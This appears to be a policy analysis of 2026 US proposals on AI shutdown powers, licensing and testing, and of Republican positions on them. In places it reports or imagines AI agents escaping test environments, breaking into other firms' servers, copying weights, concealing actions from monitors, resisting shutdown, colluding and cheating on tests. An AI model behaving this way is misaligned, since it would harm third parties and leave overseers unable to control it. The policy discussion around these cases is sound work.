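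A pause on training would be easier to enforce inside the United States than abroad. The March bill would let the Energy Department inspect data centres, issue subpoenas and publish quarterly reports on each site's energy use, which would all help with enforcement. Inspectors would need other governments' permission to work abroad. Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". That would be easier to negotiate than a ban, which would need inspections anyway. The lack of a method for enforcing an international ban is a strong reason not to rely on one soon, but it doesn't show that a ban is impossible.

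Some people who share the sponsors' fears still think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". Three weeks earlier he had himself called for strong action, in the form of an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Sanders replies to such critics that someone racing towards a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal" but hits the brakes.

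The comparison works only if the cliff is close and everyone can see where it is. Steinhauser's position also needs more detail, because a measured approach could mean almost anything. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reported that it would direct a federal standards agency to publish voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents safely. A law requiring tests would be stricter than voluntary guidelines but less severe than prison, and it would address the July incident without having to define superintelligence.

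### Who backed the bill and what became of it

Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that the sponsors saw the ban as a top priority for both Congress and potential Democratic presidential candidates. Sanders, who has run for president twice, told Wu that candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

Very few politicians did what he asked. Casar co-wrote the bill, and Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate in Michigan, called for a wider version of the ban. No presidential hopeful is known to have endorsed the ban. Several politicians support related measures that could be mistaken for it. Khanna called for inspections, not a ban, on the day the bill was introduced. Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium would stop construction but not AI development, and the pact proposed by Wiener and Bores would be voluntary.

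Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, another potential presidential candidate, announced his own plan to regulate AI the day before the bill came out.

AP reported that several current employees of AI companies signed a statement of support. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. These employees know the technology better than most members of Congress do, but a handful of signatures can't show what their colleagues think.

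Outside the industry, *Congress*, a petition by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, urges members to sponsor the bill (H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate). It bases its case on the risk of human extinction rather than on water or electricity use. That is a small sign that Sanders's move from data centres to loss of control might appeal to some of the same people. Axios judged that even if his efforts failed, they showed he believed there was an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

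The bill was always unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December, and there is no known vote on it. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. They will then be competing with other members' bills on licensing and inspection.

Casar is planning a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In early November, a day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might attract Republicans, Reason reported. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill.

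A shorter bill would avoid the arguments over a new cabinet department and over what counts as superintelligence. But Casar would still need a definition of recursive self-improvement, which the current text lacks. Ganglani noted that even software that automatically searches for better training settings is a weak form of it. Anthropic already uses its models to speed up research, which is a much stronger form. If Casar's definition covers that use, he will be asking Congress to stop the leading companies' everyday work. Otherwise, he will have to say how much faster AI research may become before the ban applies.

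## Proposals for shutdown powers, inspection and licensing

The Sanders and Casar bill would halt work on advanced AI until a new department had written rules for it. Other proposals from the second half of 2026 would let the work continue, but companies would have to keep an off switch, admit outside inspectors or get approval before releasing a model. The main ones all reach step 4 on the four-step scale. Their effectiveness depends on details such as what counts as a test and how soon a company has to report an escape.

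### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presented the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the attack two days earlier, but the printed bill is date-stamped 13 July, so Lieu and Moran had a draft before the disclosure.

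On 12 June the Commerce Department had already used export controls to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, because officials thought their safeguards too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu argued in *AI already too powerful* that the government's existing powers were not enough. Officials had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", he wrote, which gave them no defined risk thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

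The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers any company that runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A laboratory with no products would not be covered, however capable its models, unless the Department of Homeland Security changed the definitions in one of its yearly updates.

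The department would have 90 days to write a rule on shutdowns. Each company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The department would also have to consider milder controls, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or switching customers to an earlier version.

Both the duty to report and the government's power to give orders depend on a "covered incident", which can be any of these:

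- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

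Only the item on unintended conduct requires harm, so a company would have to report much more than under SB 53. The loss-of-control scenario, like Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, includes systems that people can still switch off. But Lieu and Moran exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). The exclusion lets companies look for deception without triggering a federal order each time they find it, a problem the Sanders and Casar bill does not solve.

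An emergency order would work as follows:

1. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether there has been a covered incident and, if so, orders a proportionate response.
2. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and operating records, warns users, and confirms that it has complied.
3. The department verifies this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review.
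4. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, 25 days of the higher fine would equal a year's revenue. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it might prefer paying the fine to switching off its main product. The government could also ask a court to step in, which would probably deter a large company more than the fine.

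Lieu's bill lets the Secretary give an order only after an incident, whereas in June officials acted on what they feared Anthropic's models might make possible. The bill would not have let them act unless one of those models had already done something on its list of incidents, so it could not fully replace the trade instrument Lieu criticised. It also doesn't require companies to practise using their shutdown switches. The audit comes after an order, so a switch might get its first serious test in an emergency.

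Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, endorsed the bill as a commonsense safeguard (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

### What a switch can and cannot stop

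A shutdown requirement works best when a developer holds the only copy of its model and runs it on computers it controls. OpenAI was in that position in July, but a law requiring a shutdown switch would have made little difference, because the company already had one and was slow to notice that it needed to use it.

If an agent or a thief copies a model's weights to somebody else's computers, the developer's switch won't affect the copy. Lieu and Moran anticipated part of this by counting a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss-of-control scenario. But the Secretary can give orders only to companies that fit the bill's definition. A cloud provider that unknowingly rents machines to the copy probably would not fit, because it neither offers the model to customers nor earns $500 million from it. Congress could extend the duty to cloud providers, which would help inside the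 United States but do little about machines in a country that refuses to cooperate.

Developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download can switch off only their own servers. A kill switch is most likely to work on closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Lieu pointed to unauthorised hacking by "advanced closed-weight models" when he argued in August that the bill had to pass that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

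A system that hides what it is doing poses a harder problem. Concealment is one of the listed incidents, but the deadline for reporting it starts only when the company becomes aware of it. A company with poor monitoring would therefore have fewer incidents to report than a careful one. Outside inspectors could correct this if they checked the monitoring itself.

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September speeds up a California law that calls for both independent oversight of AI companies and kill switches, Colvin reported. The developer would hold the switch, and an outsider could in principle check that it works before anyone needs it.

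The order is modest because a governor can tell state agencies to prepare faster but cannot give companies duties that the legislature never passed. Newsom also leaves office in January 2027, so enforcement will mostly fall to his successor. In November, California unveiled further proposals that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argued that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect how other governments regulate AI. The same is probably true of shutdown rules, because few governments have experience with them.

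### Three proposals before Congress

By 4 December, three broader proposals were before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The **FRONTIER Act** has the longest history. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page forerunner in June, then introduced its core provisions on frontier AI as a separate bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. In November Trahan released a revised version that adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Obernolte has not formally joined it, but Trahan has said they are still talking.

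Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package on AI safety, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that researchers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". He thought independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas, and wanted a law requiring them at every company.

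The **SAFE AI Act** (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations) is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. The three published an outline on 19 November and the draft two weeks later.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
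| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside companies |
| What a model needs | No binding federal standard to meet | Government approval before release | To meet government standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New liability for a model's unintended acts | None known | None known | Developer liable to third parties |
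| Limits on capability growth | None known | None known | Regulator can require them |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers need permission for each advanced model before releasing it. Hashim and colleagues thought it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. The FRONTIER Act would let companies release models without permission unless the government stepped in. The July version would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Fines could reach $10 million per violation per day.

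The SAFE draft would also have government staff test models before companies use them internally. This would cover models like the one behind the July break-in, which Khanna's certificates would not cover.

Hashim and colleagues wrote that the SAFE draft is also the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that evaluates AI models, require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit the inputs to development and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". For instance, it could tell a company to use no more than twice as much computing power for its next model, or to have a person approve all changes to the training process that an AI system proposes. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect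 ban fully automated AI research.

Casar wants a ban on recursive self-improvement but has not said how much AI help with research it would allow. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy would leave that decision to officials, who could change the limits as the technology changed. As a result, nobody can tell from the draft how strict the limits would be. Limits on capabilities would also be much harder to enforce than limits on inputs, because a company and its regulator could argue for months about whether a model had become 30% or 60% more capable.

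The liability rule would work even if no official noticed a problem. If it had been in force in July, Hugging Face could have claimed its losses from OpenAI, even though nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. The rule would give every developer a financial reason to contain its agents. But liability applies only after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale these politicians fear.

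All three proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which would have been hard to predict in June. The forerunner of the FRONTIER Act included a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower July bill would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, a supportive analysis. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models. Trahan's November version instead sets a federal minimum, so California could go ahead with its emergency shutdowns.

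### When an agent leaves its test environment

Suppose all the proposals are fully in force, and a large AI company is testing an unreleased model. On a Monday, staff discover that an agent has escaped the test environment through a software flaw and broken into another firm's servers. They stop the test that afternoon, but they cannot yet rule out that the agent copied the model's weights. Nobody has been harmed.

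The next day, the company's lawyers would ask whether this was a covered incident under the Kill Switch Act, because the agent was taking part in a structured test and the bill excludes those. Homeland Security could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as happening "in a controlled environment", and that the agent had left one. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", without requiring a controlled environment. MacKenzie, whose group endorsed the bill, said of the July incident that OpenAI's models "broke out of containment during internal evaluations", and it's unclear whether the bill would cover that. The sponsors could resolve this by adding that a test legally ends once the system gets out.

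If the escape does count, the Secretary could order a shutdown on Tuesday, but only if he knew about it, and the company has 15 days to report. To find out by then, he might have to rely on a call from the company or a complaint from the firm whose servers the agent attacked.

The SAFE draft would do better here, because government evaluators already working at the company would have a good chance of hearing the news the same day. The Commerce Secretary could then halt the model if it posed "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. An agent that broke into a server to cheat on a test might not amount to an imminent catastrophic risk, but a finding of such a risk would be much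 easier to defend if weights had been copied.

The MONITOR Act's licensing rule would require nothing on Tuesday, since the company has not asked to release the model.

The July FRONTIER bill would probably have required the company to report the escape within 72 hours, by Thursday. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, interpreted the bill's triggers as covering an escape from a test environment whether or not it did any damage. If Homeland Security had ordered the model shut down on Tuesday, the company would have had until Thursday to ask it to reconsider. The request would have been refused by default if the department had not answered by the following Tuesday, and the model would have stayed off in the meantime. The company might not have had to report the incident to California under SB 53, because nobody was injured and the agent had not deceived its developer.

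The Kill Switch Act report would be due 15 days after the discovery. By then, an audit of any shutdown order could be under way, and investigators would have the weights and records that the company had to preserve. Over the next month, the other firm could prepare a claim under the SAFE draft. If the company later decided to sell the model, it would need approval under the MONITOR Act, and an official who knew about the escape would have a good reason to refuse.

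None of this would find or delete a copy of the weights. The government would learn early from the reports that a copy might exist, and for that purpose a 72-hour deadline is much better than a 15-day one. The case also exposes a weakness of testing before release, since the agent escaped during a test and several of the proposals would require more tests. A regulator would have to check how secure the test environments are as well as what the models do in them.

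### Cost, capture and delay

Companies that can afford it would bear most of the cost of these rules. Lieu and Moran exempt personal, academic and non-commercial use, and give companies 30 days to correct minor or technical violations. The July FRONTIER bill sorts developers into tiers, with more duties at each level. Maloy argues for the SAFE draft on the grounds that companies should have to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that the bill gives them clear rules.

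The harm to everyone else is harder to estimate. Hospitals, banks and power companies may come to rely on the same few models, so a sudden shutdown could do more damage than the incident that prompted it. Lieu and Moran's proposal would require Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rule, and lists backup systems and earlier versions among the options. An official might still hesitate to order a shutdown for fear of causing a blackout.

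Capture, in which an industry gains influence over its overseers, is a bigger worry for the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts because they rely on private verifiers. A verifier that wants more work from AI companies has a reason to be lenient. Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, argued in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology, but that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" can. Competition helps only if customers want strict verifiers, and a company in a hurry may prefer a lenient one. The July FRONTIER bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry, which might reveal capture, but only after it had happened.

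In its critique of OpenAI's proposals, the Institute for Security and Technology suggested that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. Government evaluators don't depend on the companies for business. But the institute also warned that the strength of a pre-release review depends on whether the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model. An overworked regulator would have to choose between delaying harmless releases and approving models it had barely examined.

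Companies can also influence the law before it passes. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). After safety advocates protested, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

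In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, called for, at a minimum, binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE draft comes closest to meeting those demands. Trahan's revised bill protects state laws but lacks binding federal standards, the coalition's main demand.

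The SAFE draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. If the draft became law in January 2027, the evaluators and standards would arrive around July 2028. Some estimates that Hashim and colleagues reported in November suggest that AI systems could be training more powerful successors by themselves as early as the summer of 2027. If those estimates are right, the rules meant to limit that process would come a year too late, and only the emergency orders would be available in the meantime.

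Beyer answers that Congress must act swiftly but also "get it right", and he was still asking experts for comments when he published the outline. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government can't place evaluators in companies before it has hired them. But it could hire them while still writing the rules, or start with the largest developers. The White House has moved faster by giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, though a later president could drop that demand much more easily than get a law repealed.

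Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January will have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Trahan and Schiff, but Trump could veto any bill that passes. Even if he signed one, until January 2029 his Commerce Secretary would decide when to block a model. The department acted against Anthropic in June, so it might use this power, though Trump has called the warnings behind these bills a hoax.

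## Republican positions from 2025 to December 2026

Since Trump returned to office, most Republican leaders have argued that regulating AI is riskier than leaving it alone. Yet in 2026 his administration forced two models off the market, asked companies for early access to new ones and opened talks on AI with China. It now has considerable influence over frontier AI, which it uses mostly at its own discretion. A few Republicans want written rules instead.

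### The case against regulation

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Roll Call, transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He argued that countries would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

Vance compared AI's potential to that of the steam engine, and credited America's lead to light regulation, which let companies experiment and invest. He warned that authoritarian governments were already using AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He argued that if rules slowed American companies, a government with less respect for freedom could end up with the most powerful systems.

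Vance also argued that rules can protect the companies they are meant to restrain, because a large company can afford lawyers and compliance staff while a start-up may have to give up. His example was the European Union's data protection law, which he said had led some small firms to block European users. He said the loudest demands for regulation often came from companies that already had an advantage in the market, and he urged governments to ask who would benefit.

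He was also concerned about censorship. He objected to European rules that make companies police "so-called misinformation", and to image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. A government that can decide which AI answers are safe might use that power against opinions it dislikes.

R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's Paris speech as a vision of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people may try new things without asking first. That principle works well when people can correct a mistake afterwards, but they can't correct a loss of control. None of the four priorities Vance listed in the speech dealt with that risk. He did add that not all safety concerns "go out the window", which Hodges (2025) noted approvingly in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

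Republican leaders have made much the same argument against state laws, saying that a small company would struggle to follow fifty sets of rules. In 2025 they tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the clause from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Fewer senators opposed the clause than the margin suggests, because its main champion, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Then, in December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

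### Trump and Vance in September 2026

Trump went much further than Vance after the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development. On 14 September he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax, and said only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

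In the same posts, Trump took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The two claims are compatible if he believes people can misuse AI but AI can't escape human control. The July break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence against that view, because nobody ordered it.

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. He announced that his government would call AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", but that law enforcement would rein in the industry if necessary, according to Reuters' *Trump at UN* (2026). Police can arrest someone who uses AI to attack a hospital, but it's less clear whom they would arrest when AI agents attack a company on their own, or how an arrest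 would stop the agents.

Vance sounded more cautious on the day of Trump's hoax posts. He told reporters there were "obviously risks to AI", but that so many companies begging for regulation felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse". According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026), he did not say what he thought they hoped to gain. Asked about the calls for a pause, he did not endorse one, but said the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China. He also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on any regulation so that it would last.

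Trump's statements fall outside the four-step scale because he denies the danger. Vance reaches step 2 because he accepts that there are risks and that some regulation may be necessary, but he names no rule he would support.

### Early access to new models

The administration had started examining new models months before these remarks. On 5 May 2026 it announced voluntary agreements with several leading developers to give CAISI, the federal testing centre, access to models before release, according to EY. Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but called off the signing at the last moment. He said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*).

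Trump signed a revised executive order on 2 June that gives the government up to 30 days with a new model. The rejected draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted only 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order a marked change from Trump's largely hands-off approach.

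The order set up this process:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and choose the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company receives it.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model next and use it to find and repair weaknesses in their software.

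Every step in the order is optional for the developer. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quoted a clause that bars reading the order as creating "mandatory governmental licensing". The order is firmer toward people who use AI to carry out cyberattacks, telling prosecutors to prioritize those cases, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*.

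This is mainly a policy against misuse. It is somewhat relevant to loss of control, because a model that hacks well is better equipped to break out of a test environment. But officials can't tell from a high hacking score whether a model hides its actions or resists being switched off. Like Khanna's certificates, the process would probably have missed the internal model behind the July break-in.

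Biden's order required companies to report their test results, including any on models that evade human control. Trump's order requires nothing of companies, but officials who get access to a model under it can examine the model themselves. Under Biden's order, they had to rely on the company's account.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Ten days after ruling out mandatory licensing, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that this amounted to a licensing system in practice.

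A company that saw a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks will probably think hard before refusing a "voluntary" review. The episode also shows that the government can act within days when it considers a model dangerous, though no bill before Congress has yet made that possible by law.

This arrangement is weak because outsiders can't tell what the rules are. Officials have not published the threshold for a dangerous model, and in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported. The Pentagon had also tried to label Anthropic a security risk, according to ABC News. When officials are already in conflict with a company, outsiders can't easily tell whether they withdrew its models for safety or for another reason. A published threshold and a right of appeal would help the company, and would also help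 the government by giving people more reason to believe its warnings.

The White House has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of 2026. Auditors could examine internal models and the security of tests, which the June order does not cover. How much this helps will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether companies face consequences for failing an audit.

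### The talks with China

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September produced a plan for a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything Trump has said in public.

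Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

The incident channel could be the most useful of these results. If an agent escaped from an American company and copied itself onto computers in China, only the Chinese government could order the owners to shut them down, and a quick call would help more than a treaty. But the channel only carries warnings, and neither government is known to have promised to act on one.

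The June order, the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, the auditors and the incident channel give the administration policy instruments at step 3. It falls short of step 4 because it has published no trigger for withdrawing a model and no penalty for a company that refuses a review. It built most of these measures without admitting that AI could escape human control, so they address hacking much better than they address a model that hides from its developer.

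### What a race with China rules out

Competition with China is a good reason not to halt American companies for long while Chinese companies continue. If the United States is nine months ahead, a one-year American pause would give China the lead, assuming Chinese companies kept up their pace.

The same reasoning hardly applies to most of the proposals in Congress. A 30-day government review would delay a finished model's release by a month at most, and the developer could keep training the next one during the review. Reporting an escape or maintaining an off switch takes staff and money but very little time. The reasoning applies more to a strict licensing system with too few officials, since companies could wait months for an answer.

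Some control measures would also protect America's lead in AI. An escaped agent that copied a model's weights onto a foreign server could give a competitor something that cost billions of dollars to make. Vance promised in Paris to protect American AI from theft, and many precautions against theft, such as strict limits on access to the weights, also make it harder for a model to escape.

The argument also does not apply to limits that both countries accept. Vance seemed to allow for this in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. He responded to the idea of a pause by asking whether China would pause too, which is an objection to the United States pausing alone. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI made the related point that companies would need their government's help with "international coordination", ABC News reported.

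A Republican can still object that China would sign an agreement and cheat. This is a serious concern because it is hard to check another country's models, but it is an argument for starting with modest measures that a country has little reason to cheat on. Trump's own talks make sense only if he thinks at least some limits would serve both countries.

### When incumbents ask for rules

Vance's suspicion of the companies has some support. OpenAI had worked out in more detail how to override state laws than how to test models, and Anthropic circulated a federal bill that critics thought far too weak. But both complaints were that a company wanted softer rules. The natural remedy is for lawmakers to write stricter rules themselves, and Vance's warning doesn't justify writing none.

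Whether a rule favours large companies depends mostly on who has to follow it. The California and New York laws use a $500 million revenue threshold, which exempts start-ups from most of their requirements. The Sanders and Casar bill is more open to Vance's criticism, because its pause depends only on computing power and would apply to smaller developers too.

Trump has made the opposite argument about the same companies, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He and Vance can't both be right, because rules that would bankrupt the companies wouldn't also make them rich. A more ordinary explanation, which fits neither account, is that a company afraid of its own technology may also be afraid of losing to a less careful competitor, and a rule that binds both would let it slow down. This motive is self-interested,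 but the public could benefit too.

Large companies and their investors also ask for less regulation. Axios reported that Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants lighter rules, had raised more than $100 million by June. A politician who distrusts requests from incumbents should distrust these requests equally.

Leaving decisions to the president also favours big companies, because their leaders have access to him that few start-up founders have. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, thinks the risks of AI are overblown. Trump phoned him during a podcast interview on the day of the hoax posts, and the two agreed that there was too much alarm. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had met Trump the week before, on the sidelines of the Republican convention in Dallas. Written rules may still favour big companies, but smaller competitors can at least see what the rules require.

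The worry about censorship is a good guide to writing such rules. Testing whether a model obeys a shutdown command doesn't require judging its politics, and neither does requiring reports of stolen weights. A broad power to withdraw any "unsafe" model is more dangerous, because a future president could use it against a company whose chatbot he disliked. Republicans who fear this have a reason to prefer narrowly defined conditions for government action, with appeals to a court, over the discretion that officials used against Anthropic in June.

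### Republicans who want more control

**Josh Hawley**, the Missouri senator, has made the strictest commitment of any Senate Republican. His bill with Richard Blumenthal would require federal testing of the most powerful models. Like Vance, he distrusts large technology companies, but he draws the opposite conclusion about what to do with them.

**Nathaniel Moran** of Texas, who introduced the kill switch bill with a Democrat, presents safety as part of the competition with China. His essay in Transformer's series on the 2028 election is titled *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*. His message is probably easier for his party to accept than Hawley's, because it doesn't require giving up the race.

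**Doug Fiefia**, a state legislator in Utah, has had the most direct conflict with the administration. Early in 2026 the White House pressed him to drop a bill on AI transparency. He refused, campaigned against the AI industry's super PAC money, and won his state Senate primary in June, according to Axios. He said the state Senate would give him a larger opportunity to keep working on the issue. His win shows that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, at least in one Utah district, though voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

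**Steve Bannon**, Trump's former strategist, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, which is a stronger measure than either Hawley or Moran has proposed. He holds no office, but he has an audience among populist Republicans, whose distrust of technology companies is one reason the party has struggled to override state laws.

The Republican Party has not adopted these positions. Most Republicans who have sponsored or cosponsored bills on frontier AI did so with Democrats, and the party's leadership has not adopted any of the bills.

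### The potential candidates for 2028

Stokel-Walker profiled eight leading potential presidential candidates, including three Republicans: Vance, Marco Rubio and Ron DeSantis. The table lists them alongside the Republicans who want more control.

| Republican | Commitment that bears on loss of control | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vance | "Smart" regulation that Congress and the White House agree on | 2 |
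| Rubio | None known | Not placed |
| DeSantis | None in his December 2025 proposals | Off the scale |
| Hawley | Federal testing of powerful models | 4 |
| Moran | Shutdown switches and emergency orders | 4 |
| Fiefia | State transparency law | 3, if it covers loss of control |
| Bannon | Prohibition of superintelligence until conditions hold | 3 |

Rubio became secretary of state in January 2025, so he has mostly spoken for the administration. He has no known proposal of his own for keeping AI under control. He could campaign on a real agreement with China more credibly than most rivals, but he will share the blame if the talks don't produce one.

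DeSantis, the governor of Florida, has been much more willing to regulate. In December 2025 he proposed letting parents see their children's chatbot conversations, stopping insurers from denying claims based solely on an AI system's output, and letting local governments refuse data centres. He also opposed federal attempts to override state laws. His proposals are firm commitments on near-term harms, but none of them would make a frontier model easier to stop. His defence of state powers is indirectly relevant to loss of control, because it would protect California's safety law as well as Florida's chatbot rules.

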